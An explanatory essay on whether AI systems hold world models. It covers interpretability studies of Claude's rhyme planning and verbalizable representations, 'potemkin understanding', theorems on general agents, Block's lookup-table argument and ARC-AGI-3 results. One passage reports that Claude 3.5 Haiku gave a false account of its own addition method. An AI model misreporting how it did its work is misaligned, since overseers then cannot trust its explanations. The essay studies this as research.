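Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, though trained to predict the next word, can choose a rhyme before writing a line of verse instead of improvising the line and looking for a rhyme at the end. They gave it the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line.

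The "rabbit" features also affected the words before the rhyme. They raised the probability of the word "like", which sets up the comparison, and suppressing them led the model towards a line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, the researchers activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70 percent of cases. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their tools may have missed some plans, or the model may not always plan.

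Like the Sokoban agent's route, the chosen rhyme can be decoded from the network and causally affects what it does. But the rhyme is a plan for the model's own text, so it is not direct evidence that the model represents anything outside that text. The contrast with addition also shows that a single network can use a collection of heuristics for one task and look ahead in another.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a later Anthropic study, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used a different method and found the same kind of planning in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025. Given a first line about a soldier who marched into the night, the model ended the couplet with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the representation of "fight" with that of "light", the model wrote "morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the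 rhyme. This example is one illustration in a much larger study.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

In the addition example, the model performed a task correctly but misdescribed its method. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked for the reverse, where a model describes a concept correctly but then fails to apply it. They named this pattern after Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

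Their argument begins with exams. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every possible example 1 if it fits and 0 if it doesn't, and the correct interpretation is f*. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S for which

if a person's f agrees with f* on all of S, then f = f* everywhere

Short exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake. A language model might go wrong in ways that no person does. It could then pass the same exam without interpreting the concept correctly, which Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding.

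They used definitions as keystones and tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. The table shows how often they then failed to apply a concept they had defined correctly.

| Task | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | about 28% (guessing would give 50%) |
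| Produce an example that meets set conditions | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a non-rhyming word, and then correctly answered that the word did not rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for the first task so that guessing would score 1, which gave the published rate of 0.55. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that doubling makes the numbers look larger and makes them harder to interpret. But the post halves the rates for all three tasks, although only the first had been doubled, so its figures of about 20 percent for the other two are half the correct ones.

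The post's more serious objection is that the researchers gave no human baseline. Students memorise definitions they can't apply, which casts doubt on the premise that a person who can define a concept has understood it. Mancoridis and colleagues reply to a related worry, that one definition is too little to demand. In a further analysis, they also required a model to classify several examples correctly, but this only modestly improved its performance on the remaining ones. They also list mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. Neither reply establishes how often people would fail the same tasks, so the results show a gap between defining and applying a concept, but not that the gap is peculiar to machines.

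A second test measures whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, so it needs no comparison with people. The researchers asked a model to produce either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the result fitted the concept. A system with a consistent interpretation should give matching answers even if that interpretation is wrong. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 percent of cases, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did so in about 2 percent. Yet DeepSeek-R1 had a higher error rate on the editing task (52 percent) than DeepSeek-V3 (36 percent), which does not reason in this way. Being consistent evidently doesn't ensure that a model can apply a concept.

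One possible explanation is that textbooks repeat standard definitions in nearly the same words, so a model can learn the definition as a response to a familiar question, which would be close to a verbal habit. All of the models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, and as of early October 2026 nobody appears to have published a repeat on newer ones, so the rates are not estimates for current systems.

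### Facts that models can use in only one direction

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that language models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A, a failure they called the reversal curse. Suppose a model learns from its training text that an invented composer, Ada Brook, wrote an opera called *Winter Harbour*. It may correctly complete "Ada Brook wrote" but fail to name the composer of *Winter Harbour*. Predicting the next word in that text gives the model practice at getting from the composer to the opera, but not the reverse.

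Andrew Lampinen and colleagues argued in 2025 that this is a failure of latent learning, which Tolman's rats seemed to show when they learned a maze before they had any reason to. Models can usually answer the reversed question when the original sentence is in the prompt, so the inference itself is not too hard for them. Lampinen and colleagues found that a system generalised better on many such problems if it could retrieve the relevant training experiences. Their retrieval method always found the right experiences, so the results show what a good memory could add but not how well a practical search would work.

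Language models can also fail to use information that the prompt only implies. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, with a task that Park and colleagues had introduced. Ordinary words such as "city" and "wing" stand for the squares of a hidden grid, and the prompt lists the words met on a random walk through it. The prompt does not mention the grid, and the usual meanings of the words do not help.

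As the walk continues, the activations for the words come to reflect the layout. One of the measures that Lepori and colleagues used is

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The sums run over all pairs of words. E falls as the activations of neighbouring pairs become more alike relative to those of other pairs. In four open models (three versions of Google's Gemma 3 and one of OLMo 2), a long enough walk generally produced a recognisable layout.

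The models could use the layout to continue the walk immediately. They did much worse when the walk appeared in a user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply, with a few formatting symbols between the walk and the answer. The activations reflected the grid about equally well in both conditions, so a poorer representation cannot explain the difference.

A second task required the models to apply the grid to something new. After the walk, the prompt included examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below it, and the models had to apply the rule to another word. On four-by-four grids, their best accuracy was about 40 percent, well above the 6 percent expected from picking one of the 16 words at random. But for the simpler rule of moving one square down, 40 percent is only slightly better than the roughly 30 percent a model could score by choosing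 any word that had appeared next to the given one in the walk.

The models did far better when Lepori and colleagues gave every word's coordinates in the prompt. Some scored more than 75 percent on four-by-four grids, which shows they could learn the rule. The researchers also found that the same words' activations reflected the grid less accurately in the examples of the rule than in the walk. They conclude that the layout was largely "inert", meaning that it could be decoded but the models did not use it for the new task.

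The grid was hardly explicit by Kirsh's measure. A researcher could read it from the activations, but the models needed it stated in words before they could use it reliably. Lepori and colleagues also tested leading closed models that write out their reasoning. These had limited success with the new patterns but could not use them reliably, which suggests that written reasoning helps but does not remove the problem.

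### Representations that a model can put into words

The studies above compared a model's words with its performance or its activations. In the July 2026 study that repeated the rhyme result, Gurnee and colleagues instead looked for the activations that a model is ready to turn into words.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activations at one layer affects the words a model may produce now or later. Let h(ℓ, t) be the activations at layer ℓ and position t in a text, and h(final, t') those of the last layer at the same position or a later one. The researchers compute

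J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t') / ∂h(ℓ, t)

over many pairs of positions in 1,000 texts. Combining J(ℓ) with the model's output stage gives a direction in the activations for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. If a small push in one direction makes "soccer" more likely across many unrelated texts, that is the direction for "soccer".

Gurnee and colleagues call a representation verbalizable if it tends, on average across contexts, to make the model produce a particular word. They use an average because almost any activation might affect the next word in one particular sentence. A representation can be verbalizable even when the model doesn't output the word. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruit while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence as instructed, but "orange" was the top reading at several layers.

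To test whether these representations affect behaviour, the researchers swapped the amounts of two directions in the activations and left the rest unchanged. In one prompt, they asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answered 8, and the direction for "spider" was active in its middle layers even though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 prompts that needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in Haiku 4.5.

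Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers. This suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to find the number, and that the effect didn't come simply from the "spider" direction containing some of the answer "8". Lindsey and colleagues had found a similar step in 2025, when replacing "Texas" with "California" made Claude 3.5 Haiku give Sacramento instead of Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas.

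Directions chosen for their effect on words can be expected to change what a model says, so a better test is whether they matter more than other representations of the same concept. The researchers obtained a fuller representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a verbalizable part and a remainder. The verbalizable part typically accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variation. Swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61 percent of 90 prompts, compared with 28 percent for the remainder. When they also stopped the remainder from altering the verbalizable part in later layers, the remainder's success rate fell to 6 percent.

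### Information that guides the model without being reportable

Gurnee and colleagues then asked when a model can do without these representations. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that never named its language, followed by different tasks. They swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" while the model read the question.

| Task | Usual answer | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
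| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway (one sentence was French) | Yes | Yes |

The pattern was similar across eight passages. The direction for the true language was active in all the tasks, but only the first two kinds of task depended on it. To continue the passage in Spanish, the model must also have had information about the language in some other form.

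Another test used the length of a line of text. When the model continued a passage with regular line breaks, it broke its lines at roughly the right length without any number appearing in the lens. When the researchers asked how many characters a line contained, numbers appeared, and the model answered 46. Exchanging numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks. A model can therefore use a quantity to guide its behaviour in one form and report it from another. (Whether a system must be able to report what it represents in order to understand it is a separate question.)

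The researchers also removed the ten strongest word directions at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. The largest version of this edit reduced accuracy on problems with an unstated intermediate step almost to zero, but barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions, grammar judgments or finding an answer in a passage. The model did much better on school mathematics problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps replace intermediate results the model would otherwise have to hold in verbalizable form.

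They describe the tasks that survive as mostly "automatic" and those that fail as requiring flexible reasoning. This resembles the distinction between habits and goal-directed action, but nobody has shown that the automatic tasks would fail a devaluation test. The researchers' distinction is also partly circular, because they suggest that independence from verbalizable representations could itself define "automatic" in a language model. They acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will need these representations.

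The distinction may help explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it represented the intermediate results 21 and then 42 in verbalizable form before the answer 49. A model might be able to report intermediate results but not the small rules that produced them, and so describe the method taught in schools instead. This is a guess, since the two studies used different models and methods.

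### What Anthropic does and does not claim

Gurnee and colleagues call the set of verbalizable representations a global workspace, after a theory about the brain. In this theory, many specialised processes work without our awareness, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought when the brain broadcasts it to all of them through a shared workspace. The representations they found share several of these functions, since a model can report them, use them in different tasks and, to some extent, control them on instruction. The researchers do not claim that a language model has the brain's architecture, and they take no position on whether it has subjective experience.

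They also do not show that the workspace contains a model of an environment. The lens gives a list of separate concepts, most of them single words, without showing how they relate. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" appear together, a reader has to infer that the spider has eight legs. A reader can also learn little from such a list about how one state leads to another. The researchers cannot make sense of some readings.

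Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that the company invited several experts to comment on the study, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey while the study was still changing, partly in response to these exchanges. Their commentary is therefore informed, but it is not an independent test. Hugging Face's *J-Space* sets out to reproduce a small example on an open model, and concludes that the study does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

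The researchers ran most of the experiments on Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, all models from late 2025. When they studied how models describe experience, they also tested Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. After they removed the strongest word directions from some of the middle layers, Opus 4.6 and the earlier Sonnet and Opus models still wrote fluently but described their own supposed stream of consciousness in more mechanical language. They also described another person's feelings more mechanically. The edit therefore seems to affect how the models write about experience in general, and it gives no particular reason to think their accounts of themselves are accurate.

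## A proof that capable agents encode a model, and the lookup-table objection

The experiments so far studied particular networks, and others might work differently. A mathematical proof could cover every agent with a given ability, whatever its internal structure. The best-known early attempt at such a proof comes from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that anything that controls a system both simply and as well as possible must be a model of it, and that the brain must therefore learn by forming models of its surroundings.

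### What the good regulator theorem proves

The archetypal regulator, according to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, is a thermostat. Let S be the outdoor temperature, R the heater setting and Z the resulting room temperature. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful if it makes the entropy of Z, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is, as low as possible:

H(Z) = − Σ p(z) log p(z)

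The entropy is zero whether the room is always at 20 degrees or always at 45 degrees, because the formula has no term for whether anyone wants the outcome.

They prove that the simplest of the best regulators has exactly one setting for each outdoor temperature. Suppose that when it is 10 degrees outside, a regulator sometimes picks a setting that heats the room to 20 degrees and sometimes one that heats it to 18. Producing the more common of those two room temperatures more often would make the room more predictable, so this regulator is not the best possible. Every setting the best regulator uses at 10 degrees must therefore produce the same room temperature, and the simplest version uses only one of them.

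The "model" in the paper's title is this mapping from outdoor temperatures to settings. The online note *good regulator theorem* (2021) points out that in reinforcement learning it would be called a policy. A habit also links situations to responses, so a thermostat that worked by habit alone would count as a model in this sense. The mapping can even be constant. If a room is so well insulated that the weather doesn't affect its temperature, a heater that never changes its setting is an optimal regulator and therefore a "model" of the weather.

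Conant and Ashby concede that some equally successful regulators are not models, though they consider these unnecessarily complex. Wentworth (2021) suggests in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that their title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. The theorem shows that a good regulator need not act at random, but it doesn't show that the regulator can predict anything.

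### Agents that can pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) require much more of the agent and reach a stronger conclusion. They define a world model as an approximation of the transition function, P(s' | s, a), so their result concerns dynamics and not just state. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that its probabilities stay the same over time, and that the agent can see which state it is in. They also assume that the agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.

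A sub-goal specifies states or actions that the agent must bring about now, at the next step or eventually. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. In the researchers' example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. For every goal of up to n sub-goals, the agent has to satisfy

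agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − d) × best possible chance of success

If d is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80 percent of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72 percent of the time. The theorem states that an observer who can give the agent goals and see its choices can then estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

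This limit is highest when P is 0.5. With d at 0.1, it is then √(0.5 / 45), or about 0.105, for goals of up to 51 sub-goals, and about 0.033 for goals of up to 501. Longer goals can make up for poor performance. An agent with d at 0.9 might succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but its behavior still reveals P to within 0.1 if it does at least this well on goals of up to 501 sub-goals.

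Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.01, d is 0.1 and n is 51, the limit is about 0.021, or about twice P. An agent can therefore meet the condition without having learned that the event is possible.

### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two goals that can't both succeed. Suppose a bridge opens for ships without warning and stops a driver on 30 percent of crossings. An observer who doesn't know this figure tells the driver to do one of two things:

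- sound the horn, then cross the bridge 25 times and get stopped at most k times, or
- flash the headlights, then cross the bridge 25 times and get stopped more than k times.

The driver cannot influence the bridge, so the only real decision is which signal to give. It shows which result the driver's behaviour favours. The observer repeats the offer with different values of k. The chances of success follow from the binomial distribution:

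| k | Stopped at most k times | Stopped more than k times |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 34% | 66% |
| 7 | 51% | 49% |
| 8 | 68% | 32% |

The best possible driver flashes the headlights for k up to 6 and sounds the horn from 7 onwards. The observer divides the switching point by the number of crossings and gets 7/25, or 0.28. A driver with d at 0.1 could still flash the headlights at k = 7, because 49 percent is more than nine tenths of 51 percent, but not at k = 8. The estimate for that driver is therefore either 0.28 or 0.32. Both estimates are well within the theorem's error limit of about 0.097.

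A goal covering these 25 crossings has 51 sub-goals: the signal, then an attempt and its result for each crossing. Under the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other, the driver can always return to the bridge for another attempt.

An observer learns much less from an agent's choices when its goals concern only the next step. Suppose a driver always picks the route more likely to lead straight across the river, and chooses the tunnel over the bridge. The tunnel must be at least as likely to work as the bridge, but the choice does not show how likely either is. If the two are equally likely, any choice is optimal and their shared probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Richens and colleagues' second theorem generalises this by showing that even perfect choices about immediate results put no limit on any transition probability. An agent that pursues only such results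 therefore doesn't need a world model in their sense.

### An experiment on agents that already had a model

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of this procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error in these estimates was 0.066 when goals had up to 10 sub-goals and 0.034 when they had up to 50. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition, but the procedure still worked well because the agents did well on average.

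The appendix shows that these agents were model-based and that each learned its model from the random exploration. The observer's procedure had no access to the model, so the experiment shows that choices alone can reveal a model an agent already has. It doesn't show that an agent without a separate model would acquire one. A test on an agent with model-free training, such as the Sokoban agent that learned to plan, would be more informative.

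Longer goals made the procedure only slightly more accurate for the agents with the least training. After 500 steps, these agents had tried each action in each state only about five times on average. The error fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because most of it came from mistakes in the agents' own models.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same circumstances and can see the true state. Cifuentes (2026) removed both restrictions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

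Random choices could hide what an agent has learned. A driver who tossed a coin between the horn and the headlights would succeed at least half as often as the best possible driver and reveal nothing about the bridge. Cifuentes therefore requires d to be less than one half, and looks for the value of k at which the agent's more likely choice switches. The guarantee is weaker, since with P at 0.5, d at 0.1 and 51 sub-goals, the limit on the error rises from 0.105 to about 0.19, but the limit still approaches zero as goals get longer.

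The result for hidden states is stranger because it holds even if every state looks the same, so that the agent can never tell where it is. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the bridge and cross it as often as required. The agent needs knowledge only to choose its first action, which depends on how often the bridge will stop it. It can even achieve a goal without noticing, because the goals refer to the true states.

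Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and suggests that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could be optimal without knowing any of the transition probabilities. The goals in the original theorem's proof test whether an agent's choices reflect these probabilities, one at a time, and require almost no skill at navigation.

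The original proof also uses unwieldy goals. The choice about 25 crossings covers more than 33 million possible orders of results when written out as sequences of sub-goals. Cifuentes showed that a goal with only two sequences is enough, such as getting stopped three times in a row or crossing freely five times in a row.

### Changes to the environment

An agent with many goals in one unchanging environment does not need to know what would happen if the environment changed. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) had already covered the reverse case, an agent with one goal that must cope with many changes. The agent makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, after learning what has changed. If it makes nearly optimal choices after every change in a large class, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model from those choices. A causal model shows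 which variables influence which others and how often their values occur together.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already been treated. If the treatment is a cream that hides spots, a doctor who knows only that spots and measles go together will send infectious patients home. A doctor who knows that measles causes the spots will look for other symptoms. Data from ordinary patients may fit either direction of causation equally well, so the second doctor knows something that can't be learned from the correlation alone.

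The reconstruction becomes exact if the agent's choices are optimal, and it works for all but a few finely tuned environments. But it covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, so it does not apply to agents that drive or play games. Richens and Everitt expect they could extend it to such agents.

The 2025 paper compares the two theorems and concludes that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with changes to its environment than to pursue new goals within it. If two variables change in the same step, a transition function can predict both changes without showing whether one variable influences the other.

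### A model that the agent may not use

Richens and Everitt conclude from their theorem that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", by which they mean learning a causal model. In the 2025 paper, Richens and colleagues are more cautious. They say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. They also say they cannot make deeper claims about what the agent knows. Being encoded in the policy is the weakest of the five properties in the first section's table.

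They also conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, contrary to Brooks's view that the world is its own best model. This is right if it means a general agent's policy must contain information about how the environment works. It doesn't follow that designers have to build a separate model, since model-free training might produce a policy that contains the same information. The claim that such an agent must have "learned" the model also goes slightly beyond the proof, which concerns only the choices the policy makes and would apply equally if an engineer had written the policy by hand.

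Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may underestimate an agent that has a good model but plans badly. A network's choices can fall far short of what it represents, as when the Manhattan network lost track of its position and the chess network Leela's learned preferences overrode correct solutions.

They also object to editing activations as a way to show that a network has a world model. They argue that expecting behaviour to change in line with the edit is close to assuming that the agent already had a causal model. But the researchers who edited Othello-GPT's internal board representation did not have to assume this, since they measured whether its predicted moves changed.

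### Block's machine and a table of good choices

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour by looking up its replies. Its programmers have written out every conversation of that length in which the machine's side makes sense. Each time a tester types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line from it.

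Block compared the machine's intelligence to that of a toaster, although its replies would be as sensible as a person's. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

The lookup-table objection also applies to Richens and colleagues' theorem. They define an agent as any map from a history and a goal to an action, so a table that lists a good action for every combination counts as an agent. It would satisfy the theorem's condition, and an observer could extract accurate transition probabilities from its choices. Yet each entry is much like a habit. The theorem therefore can't distinguish between an agent that uses a world model to work out its choices and one that has a large enough collection of habits.

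One reply is that the lookup table would be too large to build. For 20 states, 5 actions and 51 sub-goals, Cifuentes's formula gives more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ goals with at most two sequences, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. An agent that can handle all of these goals therefore can't be looking them up.

But the proof requires the agent to succeed at only a few of those goals. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities (20 × 5 × 20). An observer can estimate each from at most about 25 choices, so a table needs around 50,000 entries for the agent's first actions. It needs another 400 to show which action to take in each state to return to any other. This table would fit in a small file and contain enough information to reconstruct the whole transition function. But it would have no entry for most other goals and no way to work out how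 to achieve them. Richens and colleagues suggest that learning a few simple tasks can give an agent enough knowledge to generalise, in principle, to any task. The small table has that knowledge only in the sense that someone else could extract it and use it to plan.

Block's argument holds even if the table would be too large to exist. If a table that gave all the right answers would not be intelligent, then intelligence requires more than giving the right answers. Someone who replies that a real agent must fit inside the universe has added a requirement about how the agent works, which brings them closer to Block's position.

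A better reply is that limited storage forces an agent to find structure. The 2,000 transition probabilities and a general planning method are enough to work out good choices for all 10³⁰⁰⁰ goals. A compact agent that handled every goal would probably contain something close to those probabilities, because separate rules for separate goals would take up far too much storage. The Othello network that coped with an opening missing from its training data is a modest example of this.

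This makes it likely that a broadly capable agent of realistic size has internal structure that reflects its environment, but it doesn't settle what form that structure takes. Othello-GPT seems to compute its board with many local rules, and the networks trained on shortest taxi routes gave good directions without a good map. Neither had to pursue anything like the range of goals in the theorem, and fewer shortcuts work across a wider range. But the argument from storage depends on how much an agent can store and how many goals it can pursue. These aren't part of the theorem, so researchers would have to establish both for each agent.

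A table and a compact model also respond differently to edits. If a driver's choices come from a stored probability that the bridge is open, an experimenter who changes that one number will alter every choice that depends on the bridge. In a table, the experimenter would have to change the entry for each of those choices separately. Giving the agent new goals would not reveal the difference, since a complete table has an entry for each goal. Telling it about changes to the environment, as in the 2024 theorem, would not reveal the difference either, because a larger table could list good choices for every change.

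## ARC-AGI-3 and the measurement of progress toward general intelligence

The theorem on general agents shows that a capable agent's choices encode how its environment works, but it does not establish whether engineers must build the agent a separate model. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks they must. In a 2022 paper, he argued that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while machines need far more practice, because people already have models that predict what their actions will do. They don't need to drive off a cliff to learn that it is a bad idea. He proposed an agent with a predictive model of its own. The agent would use the model to predict the results of different sequences of actions, score those results and carry out the best sequence.

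According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, LeCun wants this model to predict a compressed description of the future rather than generate video, because he thinks reconstructing every pixel wastes capacity on irrelevant details such as lighting. The paper argues in reply that reconstruction is a good way to find out what the compression has lost. It also assumes that a system's ability to generalise is limited more by the variety of its training data than by its architecture.

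Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made a related criticism in a 2025 interview, arguing that language models learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. A driver who expects a bridge to be open and finds it closed can learn from being wrong about the world, while a language model that predicts the next word of a story about the bridge learns only what the author wrote.

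But authors often write about what happened. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that predicting text can train a model of dynamics as well as a policy. Let h be everything so far, a an action and o what the agent observes next. Then

p(a, o | h) = p(a | h) × p(o | h, a)

The first factor on the right is a policy, and the second predicts the result of the action. A network that learns to continue "she pulled the lever and" with "the gate opened" is learning the second factor. Quanta Magazine describes Google DeepMind and OpenAI as betting that world models will form in this way, given enough text, video and simulation. Zhu's argument shows that prediction can teach dynamics, but not how well it does so in practice. Building a separate model doesn't guarantee that a system will learn dynamics well either, as the failures of video generators showed.

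A third position is to measure what a system can do and leave its internal structure aside. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In March 2026 it released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark based on this definition.

### Games without instructions

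The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win. An AI system learns from its prompt only that it is playing a game and should try to win, so it has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

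In the game cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint or pours the paint out. To win, the player must make the painting match a small picture in the top left corner by turning the container the right way before each dip. A person has to discover all of this by trying the keys.

The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games. They checked that each game differed from the others by testing whether one program could solve two games while being less than half as long as two separate programs. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The foundation publishes 25 games as a demonstration and keeps the other 110 for testing. The test games are harder and use different mechanics.

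Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. The foundation says on this basis that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, which does not mean that a typical person could.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the system needed compared with people:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, and a is the number the system used. A system that takes twice as many actions as people therefore scores 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1 percent. The ratio h / a is capped at 1.15. To limit costs, the foundation stops a system once it has used five times the human median.

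Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. A system that matches people on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third and then gets stuck scores

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 25%

A low score can mean that a system failed to learn the rules or that it would have learned them too slowly. An agent that needed six times as many actions as people on every level would score zero, even if it eventually understood the game perfectly.

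This formula counts only the moves a system makes in the game. A system could simulate a million moves internally, or in a program it had written, without penalty. The formula therefore favours systems that plan with a model over those that learn by trial and error.

### From half a percent to 100 percent

The best frontier model when the benchmark was released, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper. A system would get about the same score by solving only the first of five levels in one game out of 13, as efficiently as people do. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent.

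ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two very different results for OpenAI's flagship model, both from September 3. In the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, the system carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other uses the provider's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The table shows Astra's scores at several levels of reasoning effort.

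| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the provider's context management and no reasoning effort than with the standard set-up and maximum reasoning effort. How much of its experience a system can keep evidently matters at least as much here as how long it thinks about each move. OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

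News reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol's figure came from the standard set-up, and admits that TNW had published the comparison without this caveat. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, which is still a large gain.

Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, and in November 97.72 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100 percent for GPT-6.2. The list gives one figure per model without separating the two set-ups, so these scores should not be compared with Astra's 62.7 percent. The benchmark remains hard for some systems. In the same list, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 percent on the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2,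 which provides examples of each rule in advance, but only 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

### What a high score is evidence for

A player cannot have a habit for a game it has never seen, so a near-perfect score is good evidence that a system adapts quickly to new rules. With the provider's context management and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. The baseline excludes people who failed a level, which makes the comparison harder for the machine. ARC Prize now finds that a frontier model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it has worked out the rules. It had expected machines to keep needing more exploration than people, even in games they solved.

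A system can earn a much lower score without grasping the rules. StochasticGoose, a small network that won a preview competition in 2025 with 12.58 percent, learned to predict which actions would change the screen and used those predictions to guide its search. The predictions were a very limited model of the environment's dynamics. This kind of search could not explain a score close to 100 percent, because it would waste too many actions, and every wasted action on a level counts against the system.

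The novelty of the games is harder to establish than the scores. A company could train a model on thousands of similar games, and the model might learn to play them without getting better at adapting to anything else. The foundation believes something similar happened with its earlier benchmarks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct code for the colours of ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The private games offer some protection because they differ from the public ones. But ARC Prize does not discuss in its analysis of Astra whether OpenAI trained the model on similar games, and outsiders have no easy way to check.

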